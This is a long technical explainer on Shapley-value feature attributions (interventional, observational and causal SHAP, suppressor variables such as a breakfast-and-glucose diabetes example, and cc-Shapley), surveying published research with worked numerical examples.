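φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

Dropping the terms in ρ gives the interventional scores. These terms add up to zero, so correlation only moves credit from one feature to the other. Correlation can also make the observational scores look strange. At the unusual input (1, −1), the observational scores for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ are 1.45 and −0.45, while the interventional scores are 1 and 0.

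For a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP score is its fitted coefficient times its distance from its mean, whether or not the features are correlated. If all the features are on the same scale, ranking them by the average size of their scores gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their coefficients. In the Bank of England simulation, interventional SHAP would therefore get the order wrong for linear regression only if the regression had estimated the coefficients badly, which is unlikely with 50,000 rows unless the noise is very large. Observational SHAP could get the order wrong even with perfect coefficients.

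### Setting the model's inputs

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational version but computed the interventional one as an approximation, because it is much easier to calculate. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right one. In their view, explaining an algorithm means asking what happens when someone sets some of its inputs, and setting one input does not change the others. If we set x₂ to 1, x₁ keeps its usual distribution, so v({2}) = 0.

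Janzing and colleagues also show that the observational version can give a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't depend on, where most people would expect zero. They use the same model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with two binary features that always match. At (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its average, and the ignored feature, x₂, gets 0.25, half of that difference.

Their numerical tests are less persuasive. In one, they repeatedly drew four features from a dataset of smartphone sensor readings and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. They then compared both sets of scores with each feature's known contribution, which they defined as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The interventional scores came closer, but the interventional version computes exactly that quantity for a linear model. The tests are useful for showing how far the two versions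 diverge, but they don't establish which one is right.

Rozenfeld makes a different case against the observational version. If x₁ causes x₂ and we give the cause all the credit for what they share, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. If x₂ causes x₁, the same rule gives 0.1 and 0.9. The observational scores, 0.55 and 0.45, are the average of these two results. Rozenfeld concludes that the observational version treats correlation as causation in both directions at once and that nobody should use it when features correlate.

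This is a good reason not to read the scores as effects, but they can also be read as measures of information. Someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 should expect an output of 0.9, so x₂ is informative about the prediction, and a score of 0.45 for it is reasonable on this reading. Sarpong and Commey distinguish the interventional version, which concerns how the prediction changes when we force a feature to take a value, from the observational version, which concerns how the expected prediction changes when we observe that value.

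### Inputs that cannot exist

To compute interventional scores, the software keeps some features of the input being explained, takes the rest from other rows of data, and runs the model on the mixtures. With correlated features, many of these mixtures look nothing like the training data. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset whose third column is the product of the other two. Replacing only the third value almost always produces an impossible row. The model had no similar examples to learn from, so its output for such a row may be arbitrary, but that output still affects the scores.

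In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested how much damage this does. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. For 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. For the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly. Because the first five features made a point an outlier, Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five had the highest scores.

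By this test, a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The observational version made far fewer errors. The detector was accurate on real points, but the interventional calculation created many new outliers by mixing normal points based on 0 with normal points based on 1. The observational version had an advantage that it would lack in practice, because Frye and colleagues had written the simulation and could sample from the exact distributions.

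They also used census data to show how a model's dependence on a sensitive feature can be hidden. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The altered network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional score for sex was zero. Its observational scores were similar to the original's. Any bias in the original predictions would have remained almost unchanged, and an auditor who relied on the interventional score could have missed it.

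Yet the zero is also correct in one sense, because changing the entry for sex no longer changes the output. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, worry about the opposite mistake. If a model ignores a feature it is forbidden to use, a nonzero observational score could still lead an auditor to think the model used it.

The interventional score suits an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the column for sex. Another auditor may want to know whether the predictions carry information about sex, perhaps through features such as occupation. The observational score can reveal this, although it would also be nonzero for a model that used the column directly. It can even be nonzero for features that the model never received. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years,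 leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still received nonzero observational scores because it correlates with features the model did use.

Such a score might have been relevant to the 2019 Apple Card controversy. Cickovic and Serafino recall that women appeared to receive lower credit limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there are other ways to find such proxies, including simple correlation analysis.

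Impossible inputs also make deliberate deception easier. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial mixtures KernelSHAP uses, so the explanations made the models look fair.

### One experiment for each version

Chen and colleagues propose that explanations be "true to the model" or "true to the data", depending on the purpose, and they support each version with an experiment. For the interventional version, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, then replaced up to ten of them with the average value, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

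This result was almost inevitable, because a logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, and for a linear model the interventional score equals the drop in output when someone sets the feature to its mean. The experiment also measured only predicted risk, not the ability to repay. With a nonlinear model, even advice about how to change the prediction can fail. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The output peaks at x = 1, so raising x from there lowers it, even though the Shapley value of 2 at that point might suggest that a higher x would be better.

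For the observational version, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Ranking genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 at every position than ranking them by interventional scores, because observational scores also give credit to genes that the Lasso dropped.

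In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues found that the interventional scores also recovered more of the true genes when they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights across correlated features. A researcher who wants a broad shortlist could therefore change the model and keep the simpler explanation.

Frye and colleagues make the phrase "true to the data" more precise. If a model's predicted probabilities are perfect, the observational v(S) becomes P(y | x_S), the probability of the label given the known features, so the scores depend only on the data. To check this, they trained a random forest on ten yes-or-no features, mostly about other drugs, to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with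 the original forest's observational scores.

An observational score from a good model measures how much a feature helps predict the outcome, whether or not the feature causes it.

### Choices that the theorem leaves open

Supporters of Shapley values often cite a theorem that no other way of dividing up v satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the theorem applies only after someone has chosen v. They argue that the possible choices give such different results that the uniqueness is meaningless for explaining models. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The observational version of Shapley values still gave credit to the other seven.

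They also found that the observational version can be highly unstable. The most direct way to compute it averages the model's output over the training rows that match the input on all the known features. With continuous measurements, though, each value of an input may be unique in the data, so the only matching row is the input itself. The first feature added then accounts for the whole prediction, and after averaging over all orders, every feature gets the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data makes every value unique, so features that had quite different scores would all get equal ones, even though neither the model nor its predictions had changed much.

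One can avoid this by also counting rows that nearly match. Sundararajan and Najmi tried margins of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and the scores depended on the margin. They prefer Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing features with the values of one fixed baseline. It always gives a score of zero to features the model ignores, and they prove a uniqueness theorem for it. However, the user has to choose the baseline, and the method can create unrealistic inputs.

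Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the interventional and observational versions a "catch-22". Besides the problem of impossible inputs, they show that observational scores depend on which columns the dataset includes. Take the model f = A × B, where A and B are independent with mean 0, at the input (1, 1). Neither feature is useful without the other, so each gets ½. Suppose the dataset also contains a column C that is an exact copy of B. Knowing C is as good as knowing B, so A gets the full credit whenever B or C is added before it, which happens in two-thirds of the possible orders. The observational scores become ⅔ for A and ⅙ each for B and C. The model hasn't changed, but A now appears four times as important as B. If the model ignores C, the interventional scores stay at ½ for A, ½ for B and 0 for C.

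### Adding a causal diagram

Neither version takes account of why the features correlate. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third version that does. They define

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where the intervention changes the true features in the world. One imagines setting a feature, lets the change affect the other features, and then runs the model on the result. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for an intervention on the model's inputs, which leaves the other inputs alone. Heskes and colleagues deliberately drop the distinction between the true features and the inputs.

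The table applies their formulas to f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ at (1, 1), listing the score for x₁ first. The last column shows the asymmetric variant, which counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects.

| Why the features correlate | Interventional | Observational | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| x₂ causes x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
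| They share a common cause | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| They influence each other | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

If x₂ causes x₁, changing x₂ changes the prediction indirectly, so x₂ gets credit. If a common cause makes x₁ and x₂ correlate, changing x₂ does not change x₁, so x₂ gets no credit. The interventional and observational versions each give the same scores in all four cases.

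Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional scores were similar for the two days and attributed both predictions mainly to temperature. But 13°C is cool for early October and warm for December. The causal scores credited both season and temperature, so they differed between the two days. The asymmetric scores gave the most weight to season, because season affects temperature and not the reverse.

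Asymmetric scores have their own stability problem. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼. Adding an arrow of zero strength from x₁ to x₂ in the causal diagram changes the asymmetric scores to 0 for x₁ and ½ for x₂, although the data and the model are the same. The ordinary causal scores don't change.

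The main drawback of causal Shapley values is the causal knowledge they require. Heskes and colleagues reduce this to a rough causal order of groups of features and a judgement about whether the features within each group share a common cause or influence one another. The method must also estimate how the features vary together, which makes it considerably slower than the interventional version. For the bicycle data, the researchers assumed a normal distribution.

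Even with the right diagram, these scores still describe the model's output. Ad spend in the retention model, for example, would still get credit despite having no effect on renewal. To explain the outcome itself, one has to replace f(X) with the outcome Y:

v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, under which any feature with no causal path to the outcome scores zero. The paper treats "do-Shapley" and "causal Shapley" as names for the same thing, but if the forecast used the barometer, the barometer would get credit under the definition by Heskes and colleagues and none under the definition with Y.

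Witter and colleagues reduce the computation needed for do-Shapley values. If x₂ affects the outcome only through x₁, setting both has the same effect as setting x₁ alone, so one calculation covers both cases. Their algorithm uses the causal diagram to find all such duplicates. With 20 features, the number of distinct cases can range from about 20 to about a million, depending on the arrows in the diagram. A hidden common cause can make an effect impossible to calculate from observational data. Witter and colleagues prove that if the effect of each feature on its own can be calculated, so can the effect of every combination, so it is enough to check the features one at a time.

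All of this assumes that the causal diagram is known. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) compares the versions on artificial data with a known diagram and finds that both the interventional and the observational scores misrepresent how the data arose. The observational scores came closer, but partly because half of the feature sets had the same value under both definitions in that diagram. Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley method also relies on causal knowledge.

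*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the diagram from the data. That may help when there are many features and few hidden causes, but it can't determine the causal scores in the two-feature example. Two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9 look the same whether x₁ causes x₂, x₂ causes x₁ or something else causes both. The data are therefore compatible with causal scores of either 1 and 0 or 0.55 and 0.45.

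### Practical alternatives

The interventional version remains the usual choice in practice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP use it by default. Users of the observational version have to estimate the relationships among the features and need to know how uncertain the resulting scores are. The same paper reports that existing packages gave no confidence intervals with established guarantees for these scores, and it develops a method to supply them.

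Cickovic and Serafino consider both the observational and causal versions too expensive and fragile for routine use with many features. Their suggestions include combining related features into groups and reporting one score per group. Liu and Ungar (2021) had tried this in *Towards Cotenable and Causal Shapley Feature Explanations*, using American health-survey data and a random forest that predicted survival. When systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and the difference between them were separate features, each ranked below a poverty index. Combined into one blood-pressure feature, they ranked above everything except age and gender.

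A group score also fits the decision better, since treatments rarely change one of the three measurements alone. If the groups are independent of one another, mixing them no longer produces impossible inputs, and the interventional and observational versions give the same scores. However, Liu and Ungar combined the features before training, so the two rankings describe different models. Someone also has to choose the groups, and Cickovic and Serafino expect this to become a research task in itself when there are hundreds of correlated columns.

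A more limited fix is possible when one feature completely determines another, as a postcode determines a region. *RelShap* (2026) considers a linear model of two such features. When the determining feature is known, the method fills in the other exactly. When only the other is known, it uses the interventional approach. If both coefficients are 1 and both features are 2 above their means, the interventional scores are 2 and 2, while the new scores are 3 for the determining feature and 1 for the other. The method avoids some impossible inputs without a full model of the data, but it also shifts credit to the determining feature for reasons unrelated to the model's coefficients.

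It isn't clear that any of these choices helps the people who read the scores. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including interventional and observational ones, in a study with 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. Participants saw a model's risk score for each case and decided whether the case was risky. Some cases came with no explanation, and the rest came with an explanation from one of the eight versions, always in the same layout. The researchers left out causal versions because their assumptions and computation rarely suit systems that must respond within milliseconds.

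Across 3,735 case reviews, no version of the explanations made participants' decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but the explanations did make participants more confident. The study doesn't show which version is best for debugging a model or shortlisting genes, because those are different tasks. But companies that give analysts SHAP charts to improve their decisions may only make them more confident in the decisions they would have made anyway.

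## A diabetes test after breakfast

In the retention model, the features with misleading scores were at least associated with renewal. Martin and Haufe show that a feature can get a large score without any association with the outcome, causal or otherwise. Their example is a simulated blood test for diabetes. Patients are supposed to take the test before eating, because food raises blood glucose, but these patients have had breakfast. The measured glucose is

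G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the others, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. C has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. It is independent of Y, so patients with and without diabetes eat the same breakfasts on average.

### The same reading after two breakfasts

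Suppose two patients both have a glucose reading of 125. The first ate a light breakfast, with C = 20. The expected reading after that breakfast is 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, so 125 is 3.2 standard deviations too high for a healthy patient and only 0.8 too low for a diabetic one. The second patient ate an average breakfast, with C = 60, which moves the expected readings to 109 and 149. Now 125 is closer to the healthy value. Combining these distances with the 15% base rate gives

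P(Y = 1 | G, C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4(G − 0.4C − 109.3)))

The chance of diabetes is about 96% for the first patient and 3% for the second. A doctor who knew about the breakfasts would reason the same way.

The observational Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can arrive. If breakfast arrives first, it changes nothing, because the risk is 15% whatever the patient ate. If it arrives after glucose, it matters a great deal. A reading of 125 alone implies a risk of 7%, and learning about the light breakfast raises this to 96%. The first patient's score for breakfast is therefore

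φ_C = ½(0.15 − 0.15) + ½(0.96 − 0.07) ≈ 0.44

The second patient's score is −0.02. A patient with a reading of 140 after a heavy breakfast (C = 100) has a much lower score of −0.30. The reading alone implies a risk of 61%, but taking the breakfast into account lowers that to 2%.

On a chart of many patients, heavy breakfasts therefore tend to get negative scores. A heavy breakfast makes diabetes less necessary as an explanation for a high reading. Eating a lot of carbohydrate before the test doesn't make diabetes itself less likely, though a reader could misread the chart that way.

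Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, so glucose is a collider, like the car that will not start. Breakfast is a suppressor variable. It carries no information about diabetes by itself, but subtracting 0.4C from the glucose reading removes the variation due to food and makes the reading a clearer sign of diabetes.

Suppressors can arise whenever something irrelevant to the outcome affects a useful measurement. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need age to interpret the measurement. Lighting can also be a suppressor in photographs.

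### Two minimal examples

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) raised this problem before SHAP existed, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They did so because brain researchers often read the weights of a trained linear model as a map of the brain activity involved in a task. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, and the weights may not show this.

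The simplest example has two features, with X₁ = Y − X₂ and X₂ independent of Y. The best linear model gives both features a weight of 1, because X₁ + X₂ equals Y exactly. Someone reading the weights would think both features were equally informative, although X₂ alone is useless for predicting Y.

In the other example, the label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

X₁ = Y + η₁

X₂ = η₂

where η₁ and η₂ are noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier uses X₂ to estimate the noise in X₁ and subtract it. Its weights are

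w₁ = α

w₂ = −α · c · s₁/s₂

where α = 1/√(1 + (c·s₁/s₂)²) scales the pair to length 1. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. X₁ alone would classify 87% of cases correctly and X₂ alone 50%, the same as guessing. Together they reach 97%.

The suppressor's weight can be made arbitrarily large, partly because weights depend on units. Interventional SHAP scores for a linear model do not have this problem, since they multiply the weight by the feature's distance from its mean. With the same numbers, X₂'s typical score is about half of X₁'s. It can never exceed X₁'s in this example, but in a model with more features, the suppressor could still outrank a weakly informative feature.

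### Which methods credit the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what popular methods do with the second example. Whenever the noises correlate, these methods give X₂ a nonzero score:

- The gradient, which for a linear model is the weight itself, and LIME, whose coefficients are approximately proportional to it.
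- Integrated gradients, unless the baseline has the same value of X₂ as the input.
- Both the interventional and the observational versions of SHAP. The observational score for X₂ also depends on the value of X₁.
- Partial dependence plots and permutation importance.
- Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. The nearest such input differs in X₂ as well as X₁.

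A few methods give X₂ exactly zero. The M-plot averages the model's output over the cases in the data that share a given value of X₂. Since the classifier has removed the noise that X₂ measures, this average is the same for every value. FIRM measures how much that average varies, so it is also zero. The pattern method, from the 2014 paper, uses the covariance between each feature and the output, which is zero for X₂. PatternAttribution, a related method for neural networks, multiplies each weight by the feature's covariance with the label.

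The last exception is a Shapley value that divides up R², the share of variation in the outcome that the model explains. It gives X₂ zero if one uses the full model's weights throughout, but not if one trains a separate model for each set of features. Wilming and colleagues point out that all the successful methods use the correlations in the training data, whereas many of the others use only the model. But observational SHAP fails even though it also uses those correlations.

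These proofs cover one linear problem with a perfect suppressor. They show only that the other methods cannot guarantee a score of zero, not how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier simulation study, acknowledges that the extent of this distortion is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields. It recommends running simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

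### Why deletion tests do not catch the problem

Researchers often test an attribution method by deleting the features it scores highly and measuring how much worse the model performs. If performance falls sharply, they call the explanation faithful. This test favors methods that give suppressors high scores.

In the example above, setting the weight of X₂ to zero lowers accuracy from 97% to 87%, because the model can no longer remove the noise from X₁. Shuffling the values of X₂ lowers accuracy further, to 81%, because the model then subtracts noise that belongs to a different case. Wilming and colleagues find that deletion increases the squared error by α²c²s₁² and shuffling increases it by twice as much. A method that gave X₂ a high score would pass either test, while a method that gave it zero would appear to have missed an important feature.

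Retraining the model after the deletion would not help, because the new model would have only X₁ and its accuracy would still be 87%. The tests correctly show that X₂ helps the model, but they cannot show whether it helps by predicting the label or by correcting another feature.

### Should an explanation mention breakfast?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues propose a requirement called the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if it gives significant nonzero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the target. A method that gives breakfast a score of 0.44 fails this requirement.

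The requirement is meant to be necessary but not sufficient, and it is far weaker than a causal one. A barometer reading, bug reports in the retention model, and a watermark that happens to appear mainly on photographs of horses would all meet it.

The obvious objection to giving breakfast a score of zero is that the model uses it. If someone leaves glucose at 125 and changes the breakfast entry from 20 to 60, the predicted risk falls from 96% to 3%. An explanation that left this out would misdescribe the model, and CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* says that explainable AI "explains the model, not the world". If an engineer saw the zero and removed the breakfast column, the share of diabetic patients that the model missed would rise from about 6% to 21%, assuming that it diagnoses diabetes when the risk is above 50%.

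Haufe, Wilming and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature the model uses, for example to remove the unused ones. But they question what "using" a feature means when the model uses it only to cancel its influence. The breakfast model depends on G − 0.4C, which equals 85 + 40Y + U and does not contain C. If a patient actually eats more, the glucose reading rises by just enough to keep the prediction the same. A change in breakfast affects the prediction only if someone edits the breakfast entry and leaves the glucose reading unchanged.

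This matters for fairness audits. If a hiring model gives a nonzero weight to sex, an auditor can't tell from the weight alone whether the model is discriminating or trying to remove discrimination. The model may be using sex to predict how well someone will do the job, or it may be correcting for a test on which men and women with equal ability get different scores.

They also argue that people want explanations for purposes that require an association between the feature and the outcome. The researchers who introduced LIME imagined a doctor who sees which symptoms led to a diagnosis of flu and uses this to decide whether to trust the model. A doctor who saw "large breakfast" listed as evidence against diabetes might reject a model that was working correctly. A scientist looking for risk factors might make the opposite mistake and conclude that large breakfasts are linked to a lower risk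 of diabetes.

The objection is right about what the score measures, and the reply is right about how people use it. A single number can't show the engineer that the breakfast column is worth keeping and also show the doctor that breakfast is unrelated to diabetes. *XAI-TRIS*, a study that tests explanations on artificial images, sensibly suggests telling users whether a highlighted feature is truly informative or a suppressor, rather than hiding suppressors. That would serve both the engineer and the doctor, but the software would need more information than the model's response to changed inputs.

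### Scoring one feature at a time

A simple way to give suppressors a score of zero is to ignore the other features. The score for feature i is then

E[Y | xᵢ] − E[Y]

or how much the expected outcome changes when one learns that feature alone. Breakfast gets zero because the risk of diabetes is 15% at every value of C. The pattern method follows the same idea, since it relates each feature separately to the model's output. Brain researchers use it in practice. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from the connections between 400 brain regions.

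However, these scores can miss interactions. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with Y = X₁·X₂, where each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. They mistakenly state that both one-at-a-time scores are zero. The average of Y is ¼, and learning that X₁ = 1 raises it to ½, so the score for X₁ is ¼. (In general it is X₁/2 − ¼.) When both features are 1, Y is ¾ above its average but the two scores add up to ½, so they miss part of the interaction, but not all of it.

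The argument works if the features are −1 or 1 instead. The product is then 1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the value of X₁, so each feature alone gets zero, although together they determine Y. The pattern method also gives both features zero.

This version is also a problem for the statistical association property. Neither feature is associated with Y on its own, so a method with the property must give both a score of zero, yet any reasonable explanation would include both. Geneticists, for example, may hope that attribution will reveal combinations of genes that have no visible effect separately. The property is too strict a requirement for such cases unless it also counts joint associations of several features with Y.

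Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, try to keep the advantages of patterns for more complicated models. Their method, PatternLocal, takes a linear approximation of the model near one input, from LIME, KernelSHAP or the gradient, and converts its weights into a pattern. Working locally may help with interactions. For instance, among inputs where X₂ = 1, the product equals X₁, so the association reappears.

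They tested PatternLocal on the XAI-TRIS images, in which a model has to recognise shapes made of four blocks against a noisy background. Because the researchers placed the shapes themselves, they know which pixels are informative. After they used this knowledge to tune the settings extensively, PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other methods and gave fewer high scores to uninformative pixels. Someone explaining a model of real data couldn't tune the settings this way, because they wouldn't know which features are informative.

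### Removing the correlations first

Suppressors help a model only because they correlate with other features, so another possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. Whitening does this by replacing the features with uncorrelated linear combinations of them that have equal variance. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested four whitening methods and a related technique, partial regression, with 16 attribution methods.

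They used XAI-TRIS images of 8 × 8 pixels. In one set, the background noise was independent from pixel to pixel. In another, they blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels correlated, and a model could estimate the noise on top of a shape from the background around it. They used three kinds of model on four tasks, and every model was at least 80% accurate. One of their measures was precision, the share of the highest-scored pixels that belonged to the shapes.

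Precision was lower with the blurred backgrounds than with independent noise. On average, three of the whitening methods nearly eliminated the difference, although the benefit varied considerably between attribution methods. The fourth, Cholesky whitening, helped less, as did partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that is not predictable from the other features.

Clark and colleagues also applied all five techniques to the two-feature example, and the results were almost the reverse. Only partial regression gave the suppressor a weight of zero. It replaces X₁ with X₁ minus the noise predicted from X₂, so the first new feature already contains the correction and the model doesn't use the second. With many features this fails, because each new feature depends on all the others. The researchers conclude that whitening does not, in general, protect against suppressors.

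Whitening also makes the scores harder to interpret. In the two-feature case, the new X₁ is a mixture of the old X₁ and X₂, so a high score for it does not show that the old X₁ alone accounts for the model's output. Whitening also requires training a new model on the transformed data, so it cannot explain a model that a hospital already uses.

### Adding causal context

cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley, is the remedy that Martin and Haufe propose. It keeps the Shapley average over sets of features but treats the feature being scored differently from the rest. One observes that feature and sets the others by intervention:

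φᵢ = Σ_S ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( E[Y | xᵢ, do(x_S)] − E[Y | do(x_S)] )

To score breakfast in the context of glucose, we imagine setting the patient's glucose to 125 from outside. The reading is then no evidence about diabetes or food, so learning what the patient ate does not change the risk, and breakfast gets zero. To score glucose in the context of breakfast, we imagine giving the patient a breakfast of 20 and then observing a reading of 125. The risk is 96%, as before. The model still uses breakfast, but glucose gets the credit because knowing what the patient ate makes the glucose reading more informative.

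The first patient's risk is 0.81 above the average. The table shows how different Shapley values divide that 0.81 among the features, for a model that has learned the correct probabilities.

| Version | Glucose | Breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Observational | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Causal, as defined by Heskes and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric observational | 0.81 | 0 |
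| cc-Shapley | 0.36 | 0 |

The choice between the interventional and observational versions matters little here, because both give breakfast more credit than glucose. A high glucose reading is a symptom of diabetes, not a cause, so do-Shapley gives it no credit. That is right for choosing a treatment but not for making a diagnosis.

The asymmetric version counts only the order in which breakfast comes before glucose, and it also gives a sensible result. But Martin and Haufe show that it treats indirect relationships inconsistently. Suppose diabetes raises blood glucose, which in turn causes thirst. The asymmetric version would give thirst zero credit, because thirst adds nothing once glucose is known. If thirst instead affected glucose, which in turn affected diabetes, thirst would get credit. cc-Shapley gives thirst some credit in both cases.

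The cc-Shapley scores in the table add up to 0.36, less than half of the 0.81 to be explained, so they lack the completeness of ordinary Shapley values. Martin and Haufe regard this loss as unavoidable because the method works by treating the scored feature and its context unequally.

They tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. For every system, they compared the coefficient of one feature when it was used alone, when a second feature was observed, and when the second feature was set by intervention. When the second feature was almost entirely a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient greatly, but setting it left the coefficient unchanged.

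Another simulation, in which the patients have not eaten, shows that collider bias can reverse the sign of a real cause's score. The features are glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). Raising BMI from 25 to 35 increases the risk of diabetes from 12% to 27%, yet BMI's ordinary Shapley values tend to be negative for patients with a high BMI. This is because BMI also raises the two blood measurements directly, so a high BMI partly explains a given pair of measurements and makes diabetes a less likely explanation. The cc-Shapley values for BMI have the right sign.

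The test on real data is less conclusive. Martin and Haufe used measurements of eight proteins in cells, along with a published causal diagram, and tried to explain the level of one protein from the others. When the protein PKC was considered alone, high levels of it went with slightly higher levels of the target protein. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. That fits the collider explanation, but nobody knows the correct scores, and agreement with one-at-a-time scores is weak evidence because those scores can be incomplete.

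The main obstacle is that the method requires a known causal diagram. For the linear systems, an algorithm recovered the diagram from the data, but it relied on linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. It needs two fitted models for every feature in every possible context, or about 21 million models for 20 features. Each feature must also have a fixed meaning, but a single pixel may show a dog in one photograph and grass in the next.

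A mistake in the diagram can undo most of the correction. Suppose an analyst believes that glucose causes diabetes and that breakfast affects both. In that diagram, breakfast still affects the risk of diabetes after someone sets glucose to 125 from outside. The risk would be about 22% on average over all breakfasts, but 96% after the light one. cc-Shapley would therefore give breakfast a score of 0.37 instead of zero, about the same as the 0.36 for glucose. The lack of correlation between breakfast and diabetes would be one hint of the mistake, but it is also consistent with the analyst's diagram if the direct effect of breakfast on diabetes happens to cancel its effect through glucose.

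## Watermarks, hospital tags and what heat maps reveal

An engineer checking a model would benefit from knowing which correlations it has learned, especially shortcuts that will stop working once the model is in use. The engineer may not need to know which features cause the outcome. Two famous examples, one about wolves and one about horses, suggest that heat maps can reveal such shortcuts. Later experiments, which compared models that used a planted shortcut with models that did not, were much less encouraging.

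### Snow behind the wolves and a watermark on the horses

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 training images, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

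They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested it might be using the snow or background. After the students saw the same images with LIME explanations, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow.

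No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think. The conditions were also favourable, because snow is easy to see and was present in the pictures the students examined, and nearly half the students had thought of it before seeing any explanation.

The horse example is more impressive because nobody had planted the shortcut. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that feeds statistics about small image patches into a linear formula. They found horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5% respectively.

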